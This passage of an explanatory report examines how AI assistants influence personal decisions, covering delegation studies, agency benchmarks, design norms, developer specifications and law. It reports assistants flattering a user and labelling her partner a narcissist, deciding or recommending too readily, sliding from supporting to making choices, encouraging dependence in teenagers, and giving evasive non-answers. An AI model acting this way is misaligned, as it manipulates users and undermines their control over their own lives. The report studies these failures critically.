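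People who let researchers publish their conversations may withhold the most private ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a tool that let people upload their ChatGPT or Claude history, see an analysis of it and donate only the labels. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used an assistant for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations. Fifty-two completed the study, and their histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026.

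Delegating requests made up a growing share of these people's personal questions, and the increase was strongest for decisions and interpretations. As a share of all messages, delegating requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, but this rise could be due to chance. The starting figure is also weak because the earliest three months contain only 82 messages from three people, compared with 23,714 from all 52 people in the latest period.

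The trend looks less alarming for someone like Mara when it is broken down by subject. Between September 2024 and August 2026, requests for a decision became more common in questions about work and learning, but not in questions about relationships, where requests to write something from scratch fell sharply. Requests for a verdict on whether something was right or appropriate rose in both categories. The relationship figures come from fewer than 9,000 messages, so they could easily be different in a larger sample.

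### What people believe about their own use

Before uploading their histories, participants ranked the roles by how often they used AI in each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to decide for them fourth, but it was the most common role in the data. They ranked gathering information to make a judgment second, but it was second to last in the data.

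Some of this gap may come from differing definitions. The judge classified "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" as a request for a decision, but the person who wrote it may have thought of it as getting ideas. Still, 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate after seeing examples from their own messages, and 35 expressed surprise. One said they had not realised they asked the AI what to think or do 66% of the time.

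After seeing the analysis, 23 people said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount and 4 said they used it less than they would like. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would delegate less. This is evidence that people may not endorse a habit once they see it. But the tool labelled delegation "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to choose the first. The researchers did not check whether anyone's behaviour changed afterwards.

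Surveys about AI advice usually depend on people knowing how they use assistants. If most people cannot name their most common use of an assistant, their saying in a survey that it only gives them ideas is weak evidence that this is all it does.

### Whether people delegate more to an AI

People also ask each other what to do, so a count of messages that delegate decisions to an AI needs a human comparison. Cheng and colleagues asked 520 people to discuss a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to apologise after a disagreement or accept a job offer. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The others believed they were talking to another participant, but it was also an AI, with delays added to make it seem human.

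| Measure | Known AI | Supposed human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegating messages, as a share of all messages | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| People who sent at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |
| First messages that delegated | 29.7% | 26.4% |

The difference in first messages was small enough to be due to chance. If the gap came only from people expecting more from a machine, it should have appeared before the machine replied. Most of the gap seems to have developed during the conversation, when the known AI was answering like an assistant and the supposed human like a person, so the style of the replies may explain much of the result. Expectations probably matter too, since people who described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to delegate to it.

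Both groups moved about equally far from their original leaning. People who sent at least one delegating message moved further than those who sent none, but they may have been less certain to begin with. So the experiment shows that people asked an AI for verdicts more often, but not that the AI influenced them more.

The assistant's behaviour also affected delegation in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people talked to a flattering, challenging or balanced model. Cheng and colleagues classified 95,405 messages from 1,015 participants and found that delegating messages made up 5.4% of those sent to the flattering model, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The researchers had assigned the models at random, so these differences are better evidence of cause than the trends in private histories.

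The difference is about one extra delegating message per hundred. It is interesting mainly because the challenging model had the same effect as the flattering one. Users may ask for more verdicts when an assistant keeps taking sides, whichever side it takes. If so, making an assistant less flattering by making it more argumentative would not reduce delegation.

### Benchmarks that test support for user agency

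A benchmark gives models the same test so that researchers can compare them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support a person's ability to shape their own future. One model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another scored each answer, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

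In the test closest to Mara's case, a user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on its answer. In early versions, models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The average score was then 39%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical answer expressed some hesitation, then recommended a course of action.

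The companies have since replaced most of these models, and the scores can change quickly. On a test of whether a model declines to become a user's partner or personal adviser, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anthropic's models gave the most support for agency overall but came last on respecting unusual values. In that test, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the model loses points for steering them towards the money.

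Human raters disagreed considerably about what supports agency. When 468 people marked 900 of the answers, the model's marks agreed with the average human mark better than a typical individual's did (0.58 compared with 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for average opinion, but average opinion may not be the right standard. If a woman's partner has hit her and she asks whether to leave, most people would not want an assistant to score well by handing the question back to her. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

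Each of those tests used a single message. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of up to six turns with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each of the benchmark's 809 criteria describes either helpful behaviour that a model should show or harmful behaviour it should avoid.

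| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

Models did worse than average on agency. In one conversation, a user was weighing two jobs and the model opened with a recommendation. The researchers describe conversations in which the model gradually moved from supporting a user's decision to making it, a shift that a single-message test could not show. Models also encouraged dependence more often when the simulated user was a teenager.

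These failure rates come from conversations in which simulated users were told to persist and change tactics when a model deflected. Human reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of these conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Ordinary users are probably less determined. In 83% of the cases they checked, most reviewers agreed with the automatic judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. However, GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the ten models tested, so it graded its own conversations. Another of the ten, Claude Sonnet 5, played the users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish the transcripts, so other researchers can regrade them with a different judge.

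Benchmarks are most useful for comparing versions of an assistant before release. They cannot detect undue influence, because a simulated user can't follow the advice in real life or later regret it.

### Telling undue influence from welcome help

To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow real people and combine several measures. The table suggests what each might show.

| Measure | Suggests welcome help | Suggests undue influence |
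| --- | --- | --- |
| View and certainty before and after advice | Changes when she learns something relevant | Follows the assistant's verdict, whichever way it points |
| Facts behind the decision | Hold up when someone checks them | Depend on guesses about another person's mind |
| Similar decisions without the assistant | Take longer, but she knows what she wants | She postpones them or cannot say what she wants |
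| Her opinion after rereading the conversations | She still accepts the advice | She feels the assistant led her along |
| Regret months later | No more common than after human advice | More common, especially about how she decided |

The weight of advice covers only part of the first row. A better test would randomly vary which option the assistant recommends, with equally good arguments for each. If people accept either recommendation just as readily, it is probably influencing their choice more than their own values are. Researchers could ethically run this test on a choice between two evening classes, but not on a decision about marriage.

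A test of what someone can do without the assistant needs a baseline from before she started using it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate assistants that support people over long periods, calls for such baselines and asks whether repeated support leaves a user more, equally or less able to act independently. Without a baseline, an evaluator couldn't tell whether Priya's difficulty in answering a friend's message began after she started using the assistant or goes back to her school days.

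This test can also be unfair. A person with poor memory or concentration may use an assistant to plan each day and manage badly without it, much as a short-sighted person manages badly without glasses. She depends on the assistant, but she may welcome that as long as she still knows what she wants to do with her day.

Researchers could help Mara judge the conversations as she rereads them by showing her which of her phrases the assistant used first, how often it had only her side of the story, and whether anyone had paid for its recommendations. She might be embarrassed and blame the assistant too readily, as some of the people who donated their histories may have done. Asking her again a month later would help separate her lasting judgment from her first reaction.

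Researchers who measure regret also need a comparison group, because people often regret decisions that nobody influenced. If 20% of people who left a partner after consulting an assistant regretted it, and so did 20% of those who had consulted a friend, the figure would not be evidence against the assistant. The groups would also have to be similar, since people who turn to an assistant may have fewer friends to help them afterwards. Because people with false beliefs seldom regret them, researchers would have to check important facts separately, if possible by talking to someone else who was there.

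The timing and wording of the question also affect the answer. A week after moving out, Mara might miss her partner and regret leaving, but a year later she might have built a new life and find it hard to imagine any other choice. Researchers should ask separately about the decision and how she made it, because she might be glad she left and still wish she had rung her sister first.

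## Design norms and rules that would leave the decision with the user

If Mara is glad she left but wishes she had rung her sister first, her complaint is about how she decided. Developers can help with that by changing both the assistant's answers and the product around them. Her ten weeks suggest seven norms, each with a drawback. Researchers have tested only parts of them.

### Norms for the answer

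An assistant can offer several readings of a situation. When Mara asks why her partner went quiet at dinner, it can give two or three explanations and say what evidence would support each, so that she has to compare them with what she remembers. The evidence for this approach is indirect. In the three-week trial of flattering, challenging and balanced models, people asked for verdicts slightly less often when the model took neither side. Offering several readings makes answers longer and sometimes creates false balance, because a list gives a weak explanation as much room as a strong one. If the evidence favours one reading, the assistant should put it first and explain why.

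An assistant can also ask about goals and missing facts. Models tend to fill in whatever the user left out, so a confident answer to a short question often depends on guesses. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) compares its author's preferred advice in a few invented scenarios with the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave. The assistants often launched into detailed analysis without enough context. The comparison took only a couple of days, and most of the scenarios involve executives or officials, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. In the scenario closest to ordinary life, a product manager feels like a change and asks for options. The suggested answer lists some, then asks whether the trouble is boredom, money or a lack of meaning.

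Questions take time, and someone in distress may feel interrogated. A sensible limit is for the assistant to ask only when the answer would affect its advice. Whether Mara is afraid of her partner would affect it, but how they met probably wouldn't.

The remaining norm for wording is that the assistant should say what one side's account cannot show. Mara's messages are good evidence that her partner shouted but poor evidence of why. In the experiments on quarrels, the flattering model mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason people became less willing to apologise. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised its guidance on unsupported premises in August 2026 and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. But if every answer carries the same caveat, people will stop reading it, and a woman disclosing abuse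 for the first time may take it as disbelief.

### Norms for what surrounds the answer

For high-stakes choices, the assistant should point to independent advice. Courts accept such advice as evidence that someone acted freely, but it can become a formality, as "consider speaking to a professional" already has. The assistant could help Mara more by naming a person and a question, for example by suggesting she ask her sister whether she has seemed frightened lately. Assistants sometimes omit even the general suggestion. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* describes a test in which Lucie-Aimée Kaffee's team at the AI company Hugging Face told GPT-5 they felt overwhelmed and needed it to listen. It produced 710 words of advice and never suggested talking to another person. This norm disadvantages people who have no one close to ask and can't afford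 a solicitor.

A pause before irreversible steps would give a mood time to pass. An assistant could draft Mara's letter giving up the flat and suggest she reread it tomorrow. Similarly, British shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. The nearest experimental evidence is a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which people made decisions about food with help from an AI system. Making them wait for its suggestion, request it or decide before seeing it reduced how often they followed wrong advice. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

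In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break, but they depend on session length, and Mara could sign away her share of a flat after five minutes. A pause can also do harm when an offer expires at midnight or someone needs to leave the house immediately.

Users should be able to see and edit the assistant's memory, which would have let Mara correct the entry describing her as planning a separation. ChatGPT already has a page for this. A user who deletes an upsetting entry, though, may lose the only record that her partner once blocked the door. If she prefers, the assistant could keep the entry but not use it in its answers. But someone whose partner reads her phone needs to be able to erase it completely.

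Finally, companies could give people a report on their own patterns of use, as Cheng and colleagues did for the 52 people who uploaded their histories in *LLMs as Oracles*. Afterwards, the most common plan was to delegate less, but seven people wanted to use AI more and six planned no change. Participants rated the report about six out of seven for teaching them something new, but 4.8 for making them think more carefully about their use.

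Such a report also reduces the user's privacy somewhat, because a system has to classify her messages first. A company might be tempted to turn its version into a cheerful yearly summary that praises the user for having so many conversations.

### One answer rewritten

In week four Mara asked whether to leave her partner, and the assistant replied: "He is clearly a narcissist. You deserve better." Under these norms it might have written:

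> Being shouted at like that is frightening, and you don't have to put up with it, whatever the reason. I can't tell you whether he's a narcissist, because I've only heard your side, mostly on nights when you'd argued. He might lose his temper under strain and be ashamed of it, or he might want you to be scared of disagreeing with him. What happens when you say no to him on an ordinary day? If you're ever afraid of what he'll do, I'd like to hear about that first so we can work out how to keep you safe. If you're not, you don't have to settle this tonight. Your sister has known you both for years, so I'd ask her what she's noticed before you give up the flat. I can also tell you which way I'd lean, if you want to know.

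This version drops both the diagnosis and the compliment. It still supports Mara, but on the basis of what happened to her rather than what kind of man her partner is. It includes a question that helps tell the two readings apart. It suggests waiting only if she is not afraid, and when it advises her to talk to someone, it names a person who has seen the couple together.

The new answer is many times longer than the old eight-word one, and it could still mislead Mara. Her sister may have disliked him from the start. The two readings also leave out a third, in which Mara does some of the shouting. The answer still influences her too, because she may stop putting up with something once she hears that she doesn't have to. But unlike with the old answer, she can check most of it against her own experience.

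If she asks which way the assistant leans, it should tell her. It might suggest staying with her sister for two weeks, because she can reverse that, and add that it would change its view if he turned out to be willing to get help.

### Experiments with less directive models

Cheng and colleagues also tried to make models behave more like this. They counted an answer as directive if it supplied the interpretation, decision or wording, and as non-directive if it gave the user something to help them judge for themselves. If someone is wondering whether to do a PhD, facts about programmes are non-directive, while advice to do one is directive even when it comes with good reasons. An LLM judge classified the answers and agreed with two human annotators reasonably well (kappa of 0.64 and 0.66), though slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.72).

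Their simpler method was to add a sentence about the user's goal to each question. They tested it on GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four small open models, which anyone can download and retrain. All the questions in the main test had originally received directive answers.

| Goal in the added sentence | Effect on directive answers |
| --- | --- |
| The user wants to work the matter out herself | Consistently fewer |
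| The user wants to build lasting understanding | Slightly fewer |
| The user wants a fast answer | More |

In another version, each model first guessed which of the three goals the user had. The closed models guessed that the user wanted a fast answer 49% to 58% of the time, and the open models did so at most 8% of the time. This may partly explain why closed models tend to be more directive. A model's guess about what Mara wants can therefore determine whether she gets a verdict, without her knowing that it guessed. A vaguer instruction to think about the user's long-term goals made no significant difference.

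The other method was to retrain the four open models. Cheng and colleagues took 6,821 questions that had received directive answers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less directive answer to each. They then trained the models to favour the new answers using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Retraining cut directive answers about as much as the added sentence did.

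Quality scores fell after retraining, most for the models that had become least directive. The scores came from a reward model, so they reflect what raters tend to like. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which seems to have lowered their scores. The drop is therefore weak evidence of worse advice, since it partly reflects the preference for quick answers that the retraining was meant to counteract. The advice may still have worsened, though, since a small model may ask a question because it has nothing useful to offer rather than because it needs the reply.

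The researchers then showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from an original model and one from its retrained version. People who chose the answer they preferred picked the less directive one 46% of the time. A separate group, who imagined that they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, picked the less directive answer 53% of the time.

These margins are small. The two groups consisted of different people, so the experiment doesn't show anyone changing their mind. The 53% was barely statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and the test appears to treat all of the nearly 2,000 choices as independent, although each person made ten. The instructions also more or less told the second group what to look for, and 47% of their choices still went to the directive answer. Perhaps some people think better with a firm opinion to argue against.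 Still, the experiment suggests that what people want from an answer depends on their goal, so a company that trains only on instant preferences will tend to train its assistant not to follow these norms.

### What developers have published

OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. In an August 2025 statement, it said that if a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn’t give you an answer" but should ask questions and weigh pros and cons with the user.

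OpenAI's main rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 *Model Spec* rules out using models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. To avoid paternalism, it also makes as many instructions as possible defaults that users can override. The revision of 29 October 2026 names human agency as one of five core values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and care (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also adds guidance on how models should use conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

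Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to judgment. Claude is meant to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term well-being. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while encouraging other sources of support. The test of endorsement on reflection is close to Frankfurt's account of autonomy and has the same weakness, since months of conversation with an assistant can shape what a person endorses.

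Forethought's draft, which any developer could adopt, describes the assistant as an adviser and "not a decision-maker". It covers more of the seven norms than the other documents. The assistant should question whether someone ought to make a big decision quickly, alone or with the information she has. But if she asks for a recommendation and has given enough context, it should give her one. The draft suggests checking whether the user would thank the assistant for reframing her question, now or in hindsight. That is a useful test of tact, but hindsight is less reliable when the advice itself may have changed what she cares about.

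The documents also differ in how much room they give the assistant's own opinions. Forethought's draft gives the assistant a view about what is good for the user and society, and lets it raise that view openly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a framework for following instructions, resolving conflicts, respecting users' freedom and behaving safely. In both cases, the company decides which considerations count as relevant.

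There is little evidence of compliance, and it is not very encouraging. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison of current models, GPT-5.5 gave directive answers more consistently than any other model family, although OpenAI released it well after promising not to tell people whether to break up. The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI broke that promise, because it included requests to draft a text or plan an evening, where a direct answer may be fine. Models also decided or recommended too readily in the benchmarks of support for user agency, and Forethought's author found the same.

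All of these tests predate the October 2026 revision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision. On the day of the revision, OpenAI also made GPT-6 flatter users less on the free version and the cheapest subscription, but left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged.

Published rules also need examples that settle difficult cases. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers that several principles would support, so they give little guidance on cases where principles conflict. Anyone could test the August 2025 promise fairly easily by asking the break-up question in several hundred ways, with and without signs of danger, and counting how often the assistant gives a verdict.

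### Paternalism and people who want an answer

When an adult asks a question and the assistant withholds its verdict for her own good, that is paternalism, even if the company calls it respect for her autonomy. Mara might reasonably object that she has thought about her relationship for years, wants an opinion, and never asked the company to improve her character.

One reply is that no design is neutral. Training an assistant on ratings already changes how directive it is, and users didn't choose that either. This answers the complaint that the norms would interfere with people who were previously left alone, but it doesn't justify refusing a recommendation to someone who understands her options and still wants one.

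A better reply is to make the norms defaults that the user can switch off, as OpenAI does with much of its Model Spec. But under the 2025 version, hints in the context, including the user's history, can override the weakest defaults. If the norms in this section worked that way, a user who asked for a verdict forty times might switch them off without ever considering whether she wanted to. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the norms should stay on unless the user explicitly asks to switch them off.

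The timing of a question also matters. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study said they tended to let AI decide when they were under stress, but wanted to work things out for themselves when life returned to normal. Someone like that could choose a setting on a calm day and still get a direct answer whenever she repeats the question. Having to repeat the question doesn't stop her from getting a verdict, but it makes her notice that she is asking for one.

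Many people want answers at least some of the time. When Cheng and colleagues asked their 52 participants how AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with their thinking, and only 6 leaned towards being told what to do. The participants had just seen a report on how often they asked for verdicts, which may have swayed them. TechRadar's *Don’t ask ChatGPT 'What should I do?'* cites a survey of 2,000 adults in which 46% had let AI make a difficult decision for them. The survey came from Headway, which sells a learning app and calls the habit "decisionrot", so it had an interest in a high figure.

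The norms should depend on the stakes. An assistant should give a recipe to someone who is tired of choices and asks what to cook, but add some friction when someone asks where to put £40,000. This is difficult because the assistant has to judge the stakes from a few sentences. A question about a spare room, for example, may be the first sign that someone is planning to leave.

### Evasive answers

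Leaving the decision with the user can become an excuse for not helping. Suppose Mara can't afford a solicitor and asks whether to sign over her share of the flat this week. Telling her that only she can decide what matters most would be true but wouldn't help her. She needs to hear that she shouldn't sign yet, that she might lose her claim to the money, and where to get free legal advice. People who have nobody else to ask lose the most from a vague reply, and an assistant can do them the most good.

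Companies also have a motive to make assistants vague, because an assistant that never recommends anything is harder to blame. An assistant could comply with OpenAI's August 2025 wording and still avoid making a recommendation by asking questions indefinitely. Forethought's version is better on this point because it requires a recommendation when the user wants one and has given enough context.

Evaluators can guard against evasion by scoring it as a failure too. They could check whether each answer tells the user something useful that she did not know, such as a fact, an option or a reason. A list of questions with no information would fail. An assistant could still pass while giving a firm recommendation, provided the user could see the reasons for it and what would change them.

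### When neutrality takes a side

If a man hits his partner and she asks an AI assistant whether to leave, a balanced list of pros and cons treats the violence as one consideration among several. She may take the list as confirmation that the matter is open to debate, which is often what he has been telling her. An assistant instructed to weigh pros and cons will therefore give bad advice in some of the cases that matter most. Offering several interpretations of his behavior has the same problem, because "he may be under strain" sounds like an excuse.

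Supporters of the norms can reply that an assistant can state the facts and still leave the decision to the user. It can tell Mara plainly that hitting her is wrong and probably a crime, and let her decide whether to stay. This works when she has described the violence, but many people only hint at it or leave it out, so the assistant also needs to know when to ask.

It doesn't have to be confident that something is wrong before it does. Suppose that failing to ask about a real danger is 50 times as bad as asking when there is none. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds:

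1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

The earlier calculation, which used invented figures, gave about a 6% chance that Mara's partner fits the label "narcissist", so calling him one would very likely be wrong. A similar chance that he is dangerous would be ample reason to ask whether she feels safe. The assistant can therefore ask about her safety promptly while being slow to judge his character, without contradicting itself.

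Taking her side can also do harm. Many women suffer further abuse after leaving, so "leave tonight" may be dangerous advice if he is likely to follow her. A domestic abuse helpline can help her plan, so this is one of the clearest cases for naming an independent adviser. A controlling man can also present himself as the victim and ask for help with his "abusive" partner. The assistant should base its judgment on the behaviour described, and offer help with getting to safety rather than with tracking or punishing someone else.

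### The law in December 2026

Companies can rewrite or ignore their own norms. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, argues from the history of social media that voluntary commitments have largely failed to prevent harm. AI-specific laws now cover some of the same issues, but they focus on extreme cases.

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers manipulation if four conditions hold:

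1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

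The Act's preamble helps users because it does not require the company to have intended the harm, and because it covers harm that builds up over time, which fits a case that unfolds over ten weeks. But under the preamble, common, lawful advertising does not in itself count as harmful manipulation.

Even if Mara lived in Dublin, she would struggle to show that either ban applied. An assistant that flatters her because raters liked flattery is probably not using a "purposefully" manipulative technique. She would also have to show that she would otherwise have stayed and that leaving did her significant harm, although she may be happier. The second ban probably wouldn't cover her either, because distress after a quarrel is not a disability and is probably not a "social or economic situation". The bans apply much more clearly to an operator that secretly instructs an assistant to steer people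 in debt towards ruinous loans. They set an outer limit on manipulation but do not require an assistant to ask questions, offer readings or suggest a pause.

It is unclear whether a regulator would apply either ban to ordinary personal advice. The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot was imposed under data protection law instead. In 2025 Italy's regulator fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because the company had no adequate way to check users' ages.

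According to JCOTS, over 30 American states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Most target dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the new laws include provisions for minors. A White House executive order had discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but exempted child safety, which led several states to concentrate on minors. Laws focused on minors do less to protect adults.

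New York's and California's laws, which both took effect within the past 13 months or so, are typical of these statutes. As enacted, both require companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, including referral to crisis services. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires the same reminder, plus a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

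| Norm | EU AI Act's bans | New York's and California's companion laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several readings, questions, limits of one side's account | Only if the failure is part of harmful manipulation or exploitation | Not covered |
| Independent advice | As above | Crisis services for users at risk of suicide or self-harm |
| Pause before irreversible steps | As above | Break reminders for minors in California, unrelated to decisions |
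| Seeing and editing memory | Not covered | Not covered |
| Seeing patterns of use | Not covered | Not covered |

Data protection law fills one of these gaps. People in the EU and Britain can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. That data should include what an assistant has inferred about them. A right to request a file is less useful to Mara than a page she can read while deciding, but it applies even if the company offers no such page.

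It is also unclear whether the companion laws cover general-purpose assistants. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could describe ChatGPT. New York's includes asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, so a company might hesitate to have its assistant ask Mara whether she feels afraid, in case the question helps qualify the product as a companion under the law. JCOTS considers the distinction between companions and general-purpose assistants meaningless for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design, regardless of how a company markets its chatbot.

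Enforcement in the US has so far come largely from private lawsuits. JCOTS counts five wrongful death suits against OpenAI by November 2025, before California's law took effect. In such cases, a court can at least identify when the death happened. Someone who left a partner or spent her savings after months of one-sided advice would find it much harder to show a court what went wrong.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features instead of content, give users privacy-protecting defaults and real options, and require companies to disclose more about how their products affect people. It admits that there is little evidence yet that particular features cause harm across the population, so it wants legislators to review the effects of any law they pass. Such rules could cover memory controls and reports on patterns of use, because an inspector can check whether a product has them.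 A law requiring good questions would be much harder to write, and a company could satisfy a poorly written one by adding the same generic question to every answer.
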